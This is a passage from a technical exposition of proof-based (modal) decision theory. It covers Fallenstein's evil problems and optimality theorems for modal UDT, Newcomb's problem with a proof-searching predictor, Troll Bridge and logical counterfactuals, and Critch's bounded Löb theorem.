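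Fallenstein turned drnickbone's argument into a theorem about modal decision theories. The "evil" problem for a theory **T** gives the second-best outcome to an agent that acts as **T** would, and the best outcome to an agent that does anything else. With **a** for the actual agent's action and **b** for the action of **T**, the formulas are

- F₁(**a**, **b**) = ¬(**a** ↔ **b**), for the best outcome,
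- F₂(**a**, **b**) = (**a** ↔ **b**), for the second-best, and
- ⊥ for every other outcome.

This definition is circular, because the problem refers to what **T** does in that very problem. The variables in **T** are all inside boxes, so the fixed point theorem supplies a list of closed formulas **B** with

GL ⊢ Bᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(**F**(**B**, **B**)) for each action i.

The evil problem is then **P**(**a**) = **F**(**a**, **B**). Substituting **B** for **a** gives **F**(**B**, **B**), so the equivalence above is the condition that describes what **T** does on **P**. By uniqueness, **B** is the action of **T**. The variables **a** occur only outside boxes, so the problem is provably extensional.

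Any list agrees with itself, so **F**(**B**, **B**) always yields the second-best outcome. We can therefore compute **B** more simply, as whatever **T** does in an environment where the second-best outcome occurs regardless of the action.

**T** gets the second-best outcome on this problem, even though the best outcome was available to it. A constant agent that takes some other action gets the best outcome. Therefore, no modal decision theory, including modal UDT, can be best on every extensional problem.

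### Is the comparison fair?

Several readers of drnickbone's post thought that these problems discriminate against the victim in a way the definition of fairness misses. One wrote that everyone except the TDT agent knows that they are not the simulated agent. A TDT agent lacks this information because of the theory it uses, not because of anything it does.

The objection suggests a way out for a copy of the TDT agent with an extra comment in its source code. The copy could notice that Omega simulated a slightly different program, conclude that its own choice is separate, and take both boxes. drnickbone pointed out that agents that distinguish themselves from near-copies in this way might also refuse to cooperate with them in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as CliqueBots do. Each variant would also still have its own version of the problem, in which Omega simulates that exact variant. In Fallenstein's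 version the extra comment makes no difference, because the evil problem compares actions, not programs, and a rival gets the best outcome only by acting differently from the agent.

In another variant, which does not single out one theory, Omega tosses a fair coin to decide whether to simulate a TDT agent or a causal agent, and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent took one box. A TDT agent takes one box and averages $500,000. A causal agent takes both and averages $501,000. If the TDT agent also took both, each kind of agent would get only $1,000. One reader concluded that in such problems the best outcome available to one agent can be worse than what another agent gets. Another replied that the causal agent is making a mistake, which happens to cost it less than it costs the TDT agent.

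Skalse distinguishes several senses in which two agents can face the same problem. Their environments may have identical dynamics, they may observe the same things, or they may assign the same probability to every proposition. Followers of XDT and its rival face the same problem in the first two senses. If they know which theory they follow, they don't face the same problem in the third sense, because each can infer its own action and hence what it will probably receive. Requiring the agents to assign the same probabilities would rule out the counterexample. However, it would also rule out the usual comparison in Newcomb's problem, since causal and evidential agents who know their own theories have different beliefs about the opaque box.

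One can also say that XDT is right to take the transparent box, because its followers would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one. But the rival isn't wrong to take the opaque box, so the rational choice would have to depend on which theory the agent already follows. Skalse suspects that this amounts to saying the two agents face different problems after all.

In an extensional decision problem, each action leads to the same outcome whichever agent takes it. Agents can still differ in what they can prove about these outcomes, and Fallenstein's second theorem shows that for modal UDT, the only obstacle to getting the best available outcome is being unable to prove enough about them.

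### The optimality theorem

Number the outcomes from best to worst, and let f(i) be the number of the outcome that action i really leads to. The formula

φ = P_f(1)(χ(1)) ∧ … ∧ P_f(m)(χ(m))

describes the complete table. It is a true closed formula, though PA may not prove it. Let PA+φ be PA with φ as an extra axiom. As with PA+n, "PA+φ proves ψ" translates as □(φ → ψ), so a version of modal UDT that searches for proofs in PA+φ is still a modal decision theory.

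**Optimality theorem.** On every provably extensional problem, the version of modal UDT that uses PA+φ gets the best outcome that any agent can get.

The proof goes as follows.

1. Every agent takes some action i and gets outcome f(i). The best outcome anyone can get is therefore the smallest of the numbers f(1), …, f(m). Call it j\*, and let i\* be the first action that leads to it.
2. If the agent takes action i\*, it agrees with the constant agent χ(i\*). By provable extensionality it then gets the same outcome as χ(i\*), which is j\* according to φ. PA+φ proves all this, so it proves that taking action i\* leads to outcome j\*.
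3. Modal UDT, which acts on the first proof it finds, therefore stops at the pair (j\*, i\*) at the latest.
4. Suppose it stops at an earlier pair (j, i). It then takes action i. PA is sound and φ is true, so PA+φ proves nothing false, and the implication from action i to outcome j is true. The agent therefore gets outcome j.
5. By step 1, outcome j cannot be better than j\*. Since the pair comes no later than (j\*, i\*), it cannot be worse either. So the agent gets j\*. (In fact i would then be an earlier action that leads to j\*, which contradicts the choice of i\*, so the agent stops exactly at i\*.)

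Correct information about the outcomes does not guarantee that an agent picks the best one. The agent in the five-and-ten problem had correct information about both amounts of money and still took the $5. Modal UDT avoids this failure because it starts its search with the best outcome.

### Matching any rival

The axiom φ is tailored to one problem and gives the agent more information than it needs. Paul Christiano suggested a stronger version of the theorem in a comment, and Fallenstein proved it in *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*. For any modal decision theory **T** and any provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as **T** if modal UDT uses a true theory that proves which action **T** takes on the problem and which outcome **T** gets.

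Suppose **T** takes action i and gets outcome j, and modal UDT's theory proves both facts. By provable extensionality, the theory also proves that if modal UDT takes action i, it gets outcome j. So modal UDT stops at the pair (j, i) or earlier, and any earlier pair has an outcome at least as good. If modal UDT can prove that a different action leads to a better outcome, it takes that action instead of copying **T**.

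The original theorem is a special case where the rival is the constant agent that always takes the best action. To match this rival, modal UDT needs to prove only one entry in the table, the outcome of that action.

Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then found that no special axioms are necessary. Every entry in the table is a closed formula, and PA+k either proves or refutes any closed formula with k boxed parts. These theories are all sound, so a strong enough one proves every true entry and nothing false. So for every provably extensional problem, there is a number n such that modal UDT gets the best available outcome with PA+n or any later theory in the sequence. For example, PA+100 is enough for every provably extensional problem whose table contains at most 100 different boxed formulas.

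This version of the theorem is more informative than the first. The programmer doesn't have to know what the agent's actions lead to, only roughly how complicated the problem is, and overestimating the complexity does no harm. The required fact about closed formulas was an unpublished folk theorem among the researchers until one of them noticed that it was already in Boolos's work.

According to a comment on the same post, Fallenstein also checked that the result holds for the agent with an explicit chicken rule. Here the theory must prove the outcome of every action. As in Newcomb's problem, the chicken rule ensures that a sound theory proves no wrong outcomes, so the agent compares them correctly.

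### How both theorems can be true

The simplest evil problem for modal UDT has two actions and two outcomes. Suppose the victim searches for proofs in PA and considers action 1 before action 2. By the shortcut, it behaves as it would in an environment that always gives the second-best outcome. The best outcome is unattainable there, like the $1,001,000 in Newcomb's problem, so the victim takes action 1 at level 0, action 2 at level 1 and action 1 from level 2 on. At each level, the other action earns the best outcome.

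A version of modal UDT that uses PA+2 ignores levels 0 and 1. The table shows how it performs on the problem designed to make the PA version fail.

| Level | PA version takes | Best outcome goes to | PA+2 version takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | action 1 | action 2 | action 1 |
| 1 | action 2 | action 1 | action 1 |
| 2 | action 1 | action 2 | action 1 |
| 3 | action 1 | action 2 | action 2 |
| 4 | action 1 | action 2 | action 2 |

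At levels 0 to 2, the PA+2 version has no earlier levels to take into account, so every proof search succeeds and it takes action 1. At level 3, it looks back at level 2, where it took action 1 and got the second-best outcome. This refutes the claim that action 1 leads to the best outcome. Nothing refutes the same claim about action 2, so it takes action 2 at level 3 and every later level. It therefore gets the best outcome, while the PA version gets the second-best.

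For both versions, action 1 really leads to the second-best outcome and action 2 to the best. PA cannot prove this because the two outcomes are swapped at level 1, but PA+2 excludes that level and can prove it.

PA+1 also works here, but only because the agent considers action 1 first. PA+1 cannot exclude level 1, where action 2 would lead to the second-best outcome. But the agent takes action 1 at that level, so the level is not a counterexample to the claim that its taking action 2 leads to the best outcome. If the agent considered action 2 first, it would take action 1 and get the second-best outcome. With PA+2, the agent gets the best outcome in either order, because PA+2 proves both entries in the table.

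The PA+2 version also has its own evil problem, on which it takes action 1 at levels 0 to 2, action 2 at level 3, and action 1 from level 4 on, so it gets the second-best outcome. In general, the PA+n version settles on action 1 from level n+2 on its own evil problem. The next table shows the outcome each version gets on each of the first four evil problems when every version considers action 1 first.

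| Problem built against | PA version | PA+1 version | PA+2 version | PA+3 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA version | second-best | best | best | best |
| PA+1 version | second-best | second-best | best | best |
| PA+2 version | second-best | second-best | second-best | best |
| PA+3 version | second-best | second-best | second-best | second-best |

Every row eventually reaches "best", as the optimality theorem requires, and every column contains a "second-best", as the negative theorem requires. The theorems are compatible because the optimality theorem lets us choose a theory to suit the problem, while the negative theorem fixes the theory before we choose the problem.

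### Does the rival win by thinking longer?

Christiano argued that evil problems do not count against the standard of matching any rival whose result one can prove. To win in drnickbone's problem, a causal agent has to work out what the other agent will do and then reason a little further, so it has to think strictly longer than its competitor and unsurprisingly does better. The problem is in effect a computational question chosen to be slightly too hard for the agent it targets. That agent could do just as well if someone told it what its rival decides.

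The comparison between versions of modal UDT supports this view, since all the versions that beat the victim use stronger theories. But a rival can also win without doing more computation than the victim. A constant agent that always takes action 2 gets the best outcome on the problem built against the PA version, although proving that it does requires PA+2. The constant agent is no better at making decisions, because it also takes action 2 when action 1 is better.

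More information does not fix every case, as Christiano soon pointed out. Suppose Omega simulates a UDT agent that has also been told that the causal agent takes both boxes. The real UDT agent, with the same information, is again in the same position as the simulated one. If it takes both boxes, so does the simulated agent, and it gets only $1,000. It therefore takes one box and gets $1,000,000, while the causal agent gets $1,001,000. Similarly, in the modal setting, giving the victim a new axiom helps with the old problem, but the resulting agent is the victim of a new evil problem.

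Christiano suggested that the difficulty might disappear if the agent could randomise and the environment could not observe the result, but drnickbone's post had already described a problem for such agents. Omega puts $1,000,000 in whichever of ten boxes a TDT agent is least likely to take, or the lowest-numbered if there is a tie. The agent may take only one box. A TDT agent does best by choosing among all ten with equal probability, which gives it a 10 per cent chance of winning. Anyone else can work this out and take box 1, which contains the money. Omega needs to know only the probabilities, not the result. Adding more boxes makes the TDT agent's chance of winning as small as one likes.

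### No single theory is enough

A programmer who does not know which problem the agent will face cannot use the optimality theorem to pick a theory that always works. Barasz and colleagues found a similar limit in the Prisoner's Dilemma with WaitFairBot.

Letting the agent strengthen its theory as it goes does not avoid the choice. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* calls such an agent escalating modal UDT. It moves to the next theory in the sequence whenever a search fails, so its later searches can use the fact that the earlier ones found nothing. But it makes only as many searches as there are pairs of actions and outcomes, which limits how far it can strengthen its theory. If it starts with PA, it does no better on the first evil problem than ordinary modal UDT, and at every level it takes the same action as the PA version. It searches for a way to get the best outcome with PA and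 PA+1, fails both times, and reaches PA+2 only when it has moved on to the second-best outcome.

An agent outside the modal framework can do better. Suppose modal UDT searched for proofs in standard set theory, which proves that every PA+n is consistent. Set theory therefore proves every true entry in the table of any modal decision problem. If it also proves nothing false about the natural numbers, the proof of the optimality theorem still holds, and this single agent gets the best available outcome on every provably extensional modal problem. No formula of GL describes what the agent does, so no modal problem can be built around its choices. But an environment with a strong enough oracle could work out the agent's choice and reward any other action, defeating it just as the evil problems defeat modal agents.

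## Environments that predict the agent by proof

The optimality theorem applies to environments that run the agent and respond only to its action. An environment may instead respond to what PA proves about the agent, as FairBot does. In a modal decision problem, the agent's action then appears inside a box, and two agents that take the same action can get different outcomes. The theorem's conclusion fails for such environments, even in very simple problems.

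### Two problems that no modal decision theory can both solve

Patrick LaVictoire described two such problems, which he had worked out with Marcello Herreshoff. In each, the agent either takes action a or does not, and gets either a good outcome g or a bad one. The environments are

- g ↔ □a, which rewards the agent if PA proves that it takes action a, and
- g ↔ □¬a, which rewards the agent if PA proves that it does not.

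No modal decision theory succeeds in both environments, although each is easy on its own. An agent that always takes action a gets the good outcome in the first, and an agent that never takes it does so in the second.

This is because every boxed formula is true at level 0. A modal decision theory refers to its environment only inside boxes, so it must act the same way in both environments at that level. If it takes action a at level 0, then □¬a is false at every later level, and it gets the bad outcome in the second environment. If it does not take action a at level 0, then □a is false at every later level, and it gets the bad outcome in the first.

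Stronger theories do not help. Suppose both environments search for proofs in PA+n, and so ignore the levels below n. Both then give the good outcome at every level up to n, whatever the agent does. The agent must therefore act the same way in both environments at level n, and that action loses it the reward in one of them.

Modal agents face the same obstacle in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where FairBot rewards provable cooperation and UnfairBot rewards provable defection. A program outside the modal framework can avoid this obstacle, for example by recognising each environment from its text and taking the action that environment rewards. PA can verify that the texts match or differ, so it proves what the program does in each case. This method, which CliqueBot also uses, fails when the same environment is written differently, because the program would not recognise it.

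### Newcomb's problem with a predictor that looks for a proof

LaVictoire's result shows that every modal decision theory fails somewhere, but not that modal UDT fails on a problem anyone cares about. Newcomb's problem provides such a case. Suppose the predictor does not run the agent, but fills the opaque box exactly when PA proves that the agent will take one box. Let a mean that the agent takes one box. All four payoffs now have to be considered:

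| Payoff | Condition |
|---|---|
| $1,001,000 | ¬a ∧ □a |
| $1,000,000 | a ∧ □a |
| $1,000 | ¬a ∧ ¬□a |
| $0 | a ∧ ¬□a |

The highest payoff never occurs, because PA proves nothing false about the agent. But PA cannot assume its own soundness, so it cannot rule out this payoff on those grounds. The table shows what modal UDT does if it uses PA and first considers taking one box.

| Level | Claim the agent acts on | Action | Payoff |
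|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one box leads to $1,001,000 | one box | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | two boxes lead to $1,001,000 | two boxes | $1,001,000 |
| 2 | two boxes lead to $1,001,000 | two boxes | $1,000 |
| 3 | one box leads to $1,000,000 | one box | $0 |
| 4 and above | none | default | $0 or $1,000 |

At level 0 every proof search succeeds, so the agent acts on the first claim on its list and takes one box. At level 1 it takes both, because the claim that taking two boxes leads to $1,001,000 has no counterexample at level 0, where the agent took only one. The opaque box is still full at level 1, so the agent gets $1,001,000, and the same claim passes again at level 2. But at level 2 it is no longer provable that the agent takes one box, so the opaque box is empty. At level 3 the agent acts on the claim that taking one box leads to $1,000,000, which was true at level 0, and again finds the box empty.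 From level 4 on, every claim on the list has a counterexample at some lower level, so the agent takes its default action.

The agent therefore gets $0 if its default is one-boxing and $1,000 if its default is two-boxing. An agent that always takes one box, without any reasoning, gets $1,000,000. Fallenstein and Soares's program computed this result correctly when their whiteboard proof was wrong. Their corrected proof agrees with the program.

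The predictor needs a proof that the agent takes one box, but no such proof exists because the agent searches for a way to get $1,001,000. If PA proved that the agent takes one box, it would also prove that taking two boxes leads to $1,001,000, and the agent would take two. The search works like the chicken rule, and an agent with an explicit chicken rule finds the box empty for the same reason.

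Calculating the levels shows that a predictor that searches for proofs leaves the box empty for every combination of theories PA+m for the agent and PA+n for the predictor. When the predictor runs the agent instead, PA+2 can prove that the agent takes one box. Having the predictor search for proofs in PA+2 still doesn't fill the box, because it changes the environment and therefore the agent's behaviour.

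If the programmer leaves the unattainable $1,001,000 off the list of payoffs, PA can prove that the agent takes one box, as it can when the predictor runs the agent. Here the predictor relies on that proof, so the agent gets $1 million. However, the programmer has to know in advance which payoffs are unattainable, and the agent has to consider one-boxing first.

With two-boxing first and all four payoffs on the list, the result is worse:

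| Level | Claim the agent acts on | Action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | two boxes lead to $1,001,000 | two boxes | $1,001,000 |
| 1 | two boxes lead to $1,001,000 | two boxes | $1,000 |
| 2 | one box leads to $1,001,000 | one box | $0 |
| 3 and above | one box leads to $0 | one box | $0 |

The agent takes one box and gets nothing, whatever its default. PA cannot prove that taking two boxes leads to $1,000, because two-boxing led to $1,001,000 at level 0. But PA can prove that taking one box leads to $0, and modal UDT acts on any implication it finds, even one with the worst outcome. An agent that did not search for proofs of the worst outcome would take its default action instead, and would get $1,000 if that default was two-boxing.

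### An action that looks bad because the agent avoids it

In Newcomb's problem with this predictor, the agent runs out of useful proofs. Fallenstein found a case where it has a proof about every action and still makes the wrong choice. The agent can take action 2 and get $5. If it takes action 1 it gets $10, unless PA proves that it does not take action 1, in which case it gets nothing. With a₁ and a₂ for the two actions, the formulas are

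- a₁ ∧ ¬□¬a₁ for $10,
- a₂ for $5, and
- a₁ ∧ □¬a₁ for nothing.

PA is sound, so it never proves that an agent doesn't take an action that the agent does take. Every agent that takes action 1 therefore gets $10. In reality the outcome depends only on the action, but PA cannot prove this. The problem is therefore not provably extensional, and the optimality theorem does not apply.

Modal UDT with PA takes action 2. Fallenstein used Löb's theorem to show that PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, then it is provable that the agent does not. PA therefore proves that taking action 1 leads to nothing. The table shows why, and what happens with PA+1. Each entry gives the action and the payoff.

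| Level | PA, action 1 first | PA, action 2 first | PA+1, action 1 first | PA+1, action 2 first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, $0 | 2, $5 | 1, $0 | 2, $5 |
| 1 | 2, $5 | 1, $0 | 1, $10 | 2, $5 |
| 2 | 2, $5 | 2, $5 | 1, $10 | 1, $0 |
| 3 | 2, $5 | 2, $5 | 1, $10 | 2, $5 |

In the first two columns, the agent takes action 1 at only one level. Because it does not take action 1 at any lower level, it is provable at that level that the agent does not take action 1, and the agent gets nothing. This is the agent's only evidence about action 1, so it avoids that action at every higher level.

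With PA+1, the agent escapes if it considers action 1 first. Its searches ignore level 0, so they all succeed at level 1 and it takes action 1 there. Because it also took action 1 at level 0, it gets $10, and it takes action 1 from then on. If it considers action 2 first, it doesn't try action 1 until level 2 and gets nothing. This order also fails with any PA+n, because the agent takes action 2 at levels 0 to n and has never taken action 1 before it tries it at level n+1.

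The escape also fails if the environment withholds the $10 whenever PA+1 proves that the agent does not take action 1. An agent that uses PA+1 then takes action 2 in either order. An agent that uses PA+n fails in the same way on the version of the problem for PA+n.

### Troll Bridge

In a better-known problem, modal UDT with PA makes the same choice at every level if it considers the risky action first. Sam Eisenstat devised the mathematics, and Abram Demski retold it as a story in *Troll Bridge*. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up −10, and not crossing 0. In the basic version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent.

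PA is consistent, so crossing is safe. Apart from the payoffs, this is the same as the earlier choice between a certain $5 and a closed box that contains $10 if PA is consistent. If an agent crosses only when PA proves that crossing leads to a payoff of 10, it crosses at level 0, where PA is inconsistent, and the bridge blows up. At every later level, the agent does not cross. PA therefore proves that if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up. Demski's version of the proof, which reasons entirely inside PA, goes as follows.

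1. Suppose it is provable that crossing leads to −10, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it finds a proof that crossing leads to 10. So PA proves that crossing leads both to −10 and to 10, and hence that the agent does not cross.
3. PA can also verify that the agent's search succeeded, so it proves that the agent does cross. PA is therefore inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge.
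4. So if it is provable that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10.
5. By Löb's theorem, crossing leads to −10.

Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up. The agent seems to reason as if crossing could make PA inconsistent. Demski has no objection to the agent's decision to stay, because an agent that acts only on proofs cannot be expected to cross a bridge whose safety depends on the consistency of its own logic.

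A commenter pointed out that the argument depends on the details of the agent's code. This is also true of modal UDT. As with the closed box, it takes the risk if it considers the safe action first, because it then first tries crossing at level 1, where PA is consistent. Demski replied that the troll can be adapted to punish whatever counts as a bad reason in a given agent's code. Fallenstein's problem is in effect such a troll, since it punishes the agent for crossing when it is provable that the agent does not cross. It defeats the PA version whichever action the agent considers first.

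An agent that weighs risks should be willing to cross without a proof of safety if the danger is small enough, though a cautious agent might refuse. Demski therefore considers a probabilistic version of the problem, in which the agent assigns probability 1 to whatever its logic proves and takes the action with the highest expected value. If it assigns probability 0 to an action, it takes that action at once, as the chicken rule requires. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule.

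Suppose again that crossing provably leads to −10. The agent then values crossing at −10 and staying at 0, so it would cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, crossing therefore provably leads to −10, and the agent stays. It stays however small the penalty is, because it is certain of the explosion. With a penalty of only 0.000001, crossing would be worth the risk whenever the chance of safety was above about one in ten million.

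Occasionally crossing at random to learn from experience doesn't solve the problem if the troll also punishes random crossings. Demski describes an agent that gets its probabilities from logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before one can prove or refute them. It may cross safely many times, collecting 10 each time, then find the proof and stop crossing. An agent that learns only from rewards, without logical reasoning, avoids this problem if it starts out expecting crossing to be good.

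These examples create a dilemma for agent design. An agent without something like the chicken rule can reject a good action because of a spurious proof. But the rule makes the agent take certain actions only when its logic has failed, so it may judge those actions by what happens in such situations.

### Defences of the agent's choice

Several readers of *Troll Bridge* thought the agent was reasoning well. One put its argument informally: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I must have proved my own consistency, so I am inconsistent and the bridge will blow up. Another pointed out that an outside observer who knew the agent's source code and saw it step onto the bridge would be right to expect an explosion. On this view, the agent correctly understands what kind of agent it is, and is not at fault for wanting a certainty that logic cannot provide.

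Demski answered with an example from chess. Suppose a player sees that moving the queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves, but reasons that only poor players endanger their queen, that a poor player would bungle the next moves, and that the move is therefore bad. When one of the defenders pressed the point, Demski conceded that it can make sense to expect poor play after a move that looks foolish on independent grounds. But it makes no sense for the move to look foolish only because the player expects to play badly after it.

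It is debatable whether the proof-based agent's reasoning is circular in this way. The agent has some independent reason for caution, because it cannot prove that its logic is consistent and is designed never to take a risk. The agent that uses probabilities has no such reason, and Demski's argument relies mainly on that agent. Some supporters of proof-based decision theory maintain that an agent can sensibly regard its action as controlling whether PA is consistent, and that the problem is therefore unfair. Demski agrees that the argument depends on whether an agent can sensibly do this.

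*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes related reasoning in a theory of learning agents that does not use provability logic. An agent that considers an action it would never take concludes that it must be in a different universe from the one it thought it was in. The theory's definition of equilibrium includes this inference, which makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Treating one's own action as evidence about the world can therefore be useful, but that does not justify it on the bridge, where the evidence comes only from the agent's refusal to cross.

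### Judging an agent's alternatives from outside

Fallenstein's *Third-person counterfactuals* distinguishes two kinds of counterfactual. An agent considers a first-person counterfactual when it asks what would happen if it took an action. Someone considers a third-person counterfactual when they ask whether another agent should have acted differently. The optimality theorem addresses the third-person question by replacing the agent with another agent and comparing their outcomes. Fallenstein calls this a physical counterfactual and says that the researchers chose it because it was easier to analyse. The logical counterfactual, which concerns what this same agent would have got if its own code had returned a different action, seems to matter more.

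Soares had tried to answer that question by proof in *A different angle on UDT*. The post defines a procedure that takes any environment and any agent, goes through the outcomes from best to worst, and recommends the first action it finds that provably leads to one of them. If the agent is modal UDT, the procedure is modal UDT itself. But suppose the agent always chooses Low, in an environment that pays 3 for High, 2 for Medium and 1 for Low. PA proves that the agent chooses neither High nor Medium, so it proves that each of them leads to 3. The procedure recommends whichever of the two it checks first, which may be Medium.

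Fallenstein's definition avoids this mistake by sometimes giving no answer. Action i leads to outcome j if PA proves that taking action i implies outcome j, and does not prove that the agent does not take action i. For modal agents and environments, one can read the answer off the table of levels:

- If the agent takes the action at one or more levels and always gets the same outcome there, the action leads to that outcome.
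- If the agent takes the action at several levels and gets different outcomes, the counterfactual is ambiguous.
- If the agent never takes the action at any level, there are not enough counterfactuals to say what it leads to.

The definition doesn't determine an answer for High or Medium when the agent always chooses Low. It also doesn't determine one for Newcomb's problem with a proving predictor when one-boxing comes first, because one-boxing yields $1,000,000 at level 0 and $0 at level 3, while two-boxing yields $1,001,000 at level 1 and $1,000 at level 2. In both cases, the lack of an answer at least indicates that something is missing.

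The evil problems, which reward any agent that acts differently from their victim, look less troubling by this logical standard, because the victim had no better option. If the victim had acted differently, the environment's copy of it would have done so too, so the victim gets the second-best outcome at every level, whichever action it takes there.

Fallenstein calls a problem fully informative for an agent if every action leads to some outcome, and sufficiently informative if it is fully informative or if some action provably leads to the best outcome. On every sufficiently informative problem, modal UDT gets the best outcome that any of its actions leads to, or the best outcome on the list. This follows almost immediately because the agent looks for the best outcomes first, so it cannot stop at a worse one while a proof of a better one exists.

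Fallenstein's problem with actions 1 and 2 shows that the definition of a sufficiently informative problem does not identify the cases where one can expect modal UDT to do well, which was its purpose. In the version with PA, action 1 leads to nothing and action 2 leads to $5, so the problem is fully informative and the agent's choice of action 2 counts as optimal under the theorem. This judgement from outside contains the same error as the agent's reasoning because both rely on the same levels.

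Commenters on *Third-person counterfactuals* considered allowing proofs in PA+n to exclude low levels with misleading outcomes. This can remove ambiguities. In Newcomb's problem, if the agent considers one-boxing first and two-boxes by default, PA+2 leaves only levels where one-boxing yields $0 and two-boxing yields $1,000. But it does not correct the verdict on Fallenstein's problem. If the agent considers action 1 first, it takes that action only at level 0, so a stronger theory removes the misleading evidence and leaves no evidence about action 1.

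### What provable implication leaves out

Before Eisenstat's example, Scott Garrabrant had suggested another way to tell good counterfactuals from spurious ones. He conjectured informally that ψ is a genuine consequence of φ if the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → ¬ψ. Most people at the workshop where he proposed this expected it to be false, but they went so long without finding a good counterexample that they began to call it the "trolljecture".

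Eisenstat refuted the conjecture in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, using what became the Troll Bridge problem. PA proves that crossing leads to an explosion and does not prove that crossing is safe, so the conjecture counts the explosion as a genuine consequence of crossing. The example also works for an agent that searches only for proofs up to some length n. In that case, PA has a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, and the proof's length grows only with the logarithm of n. PA can also prove that crossing is safe, by tracing the agent's computation and showing that it does not cross, but any such proof is longer than n. LaVictoire later proposed a revised measure of distance between statements in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, and Eisenstat found a counterexample to that too.

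Eisenstat locates the fault in the step from "the agent crosses" to "its proof search succeeded". The search causes the action, so this step reasons backwards from an effect to its cause. Such reasoning is sound for learning about the world from an observed action, but not for predicting what an action would bring about. Causal decision theory avoids this mistake by cutting the links between an action and its causes before working out the effects. Nobody has found a satisfactory way to do the same for logical facts.

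Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, examine the obvious approach, a graph in which the agent's algorithm is a single node that determines the actions of all its copies. Drawing this graph requires recognising the algorithm even when it is disguised or written in another language, and connecting it correctly to an opponent that does the same as the agent 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. Even with the graph, it is unclear how changing one algorithm's output should affect others that merely reason about it. Searching for proofs makes the graph unnecessary, but Soares and Fallenstein doubt that logical implication is the right substitute.

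Philosophers disagree about a more general version of the question. A counterpossible is a conditional whose first part is impossible, and the standard theory of counterfactuals makes every counterpossible true. In *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026), Huang and Wen give two examples about the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised" seems true, but "If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" seems false. Opponents of the standard theory add impossible worlds where the first part holds and the second may not.

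The levels in modal UDT act as impossible worlds where the agent takes actions it does not really take. Classical logic still holds in them, as it does in one of the two kinds of impossible world that Huang and Wen distinguish. In the other kind, contradictions can be true. Huang and Wen's semantics leaves open which worlds are relevant to a given supposition. That choice goes wrong on the bridge, because modal UDT considers every level where the agent crosses, and the only such level is one where PA is inconsistent.

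*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a proposed remedy, a subjective theory of counterfactuals. An inferential theory requires that if the agent takes an action, the outcome it expected from that action must follow. A subjective theory drops this rule and distinguishes between asking what would happen if the agent acted and learning that it has acted. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski notes that an agent with such a separate notion of counterfactuals can cross the bridge while still accepting every proof it finds.

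Demski proposes that the agent learn these counterfactuals from experience. They have to be accurate only for the actions the agent takes, so an agent that has safely crossed many similar bridges can keep expecting to cross safely. A commenter on *Troll Bridge* worried that an agent whose expectations contradict what it can prove might also ignore proofs that matter. Demski accepts this risk as unavoidable, because an agent whose expectations always follow provable implications will refuse to cross.

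## Replacing unlimited proof search with methods that can run

FairBot's action depends on whether PA proves a certain sentence, and no program can decide this for every sentence. If FairBot searches only proofs of at most k characters, it becomes a program that always halts. But the argument that two FairBots cooperate uses Löb's theorem, which is false if one simply replaces "provable" with "provable in at most k characters".

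### Why a length limit breaks Löb's theorem

□ₖφ means "φ has a proof of at most k characters". For any false sentence φ and a fixed limit such as k = 1,000, none of the finitely many strings of up to k characters is a proof of φ, because PA is sound. PA can confirm this by checking the strings one by one, so it proves ¬□ₖφ, and hence □ₖφ → φ. If Löb's theorem held for □ₖ, PA would also prove φ, which is false.

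The length limit also causes problems within the proof of Löb's theorem. That proof chains other proofs together and uses the fact that PA can verify its own proofs. Both steps produce longer proofs, which may exceed the limit.

Critch (2016) solved both problems by replacing the single sentence with a family of sentences p[k], one for each number k, and requiring one proof that covers the whole family. Checking strings one by one gives a separate proof for each k, which does not meet this requirement. The journal version is *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019).

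**Bounded Löb's theorem.** Let p[k] be a formula with one free variable k, and let f be an increasing computable function that grows fast enough. Suppose PA proves that for every k above some k₁, if p[k] has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p[k] holds. Then there is a number k₂ such that PA proves p[k] for every k above k₂.

How fast f must grow depends on how much space PA needs to verify a proof. Critch and colleagues assume that verifying a proof of n characters takes at most a fixed multiple of n. Under that assumption, f grows fast enough if f(k) outgrows every constant multiple of lg k, the base-2 logarithm of k, which is roughly the number of binary digits in k. The function f(k) = k satisfies this. Their definition, as written, requires f(k) to exceed only some positive multiple of lg k, which is too weak. Writing down k takes about lg k characters, so if f(k) is smaller than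 that, no proof of p[k] fits, and the premise holds even when p[k] is false.

The proof follows Löb's, with a running account of the lengths. Let g(k) be C · lg k, where C is a large constant.

1. By the diagonal lemma there is a formula ψ[k] that PA proves equivalent to "if ψ[k] has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p[k]".
2. Suppose ψ[k] has such a proof. PA can verify it, at the cost of a fixed multiple of g(k). Combining the verification with ψ[k] itself gives a proof of p[k], whose length is still only a multiple of lg k.
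3. For large k this length is below f(k), so p[k] follows by the premise of the theorem.
4. Steps 2 and 3 show in PA that for all large k, if ψ[k] has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p[k]. By step 1 this is ψ[k]. PA therefore has a single proof, of some fixed length N, that ψ[k] holds for all large k.
5. To prove ψ[k] for one particular k, one writes that number into the general proof, which adds about lg k characters for each place where k appears. If C is large enough, the result fits within g(k) characters for all large k, and PA can verify this too.
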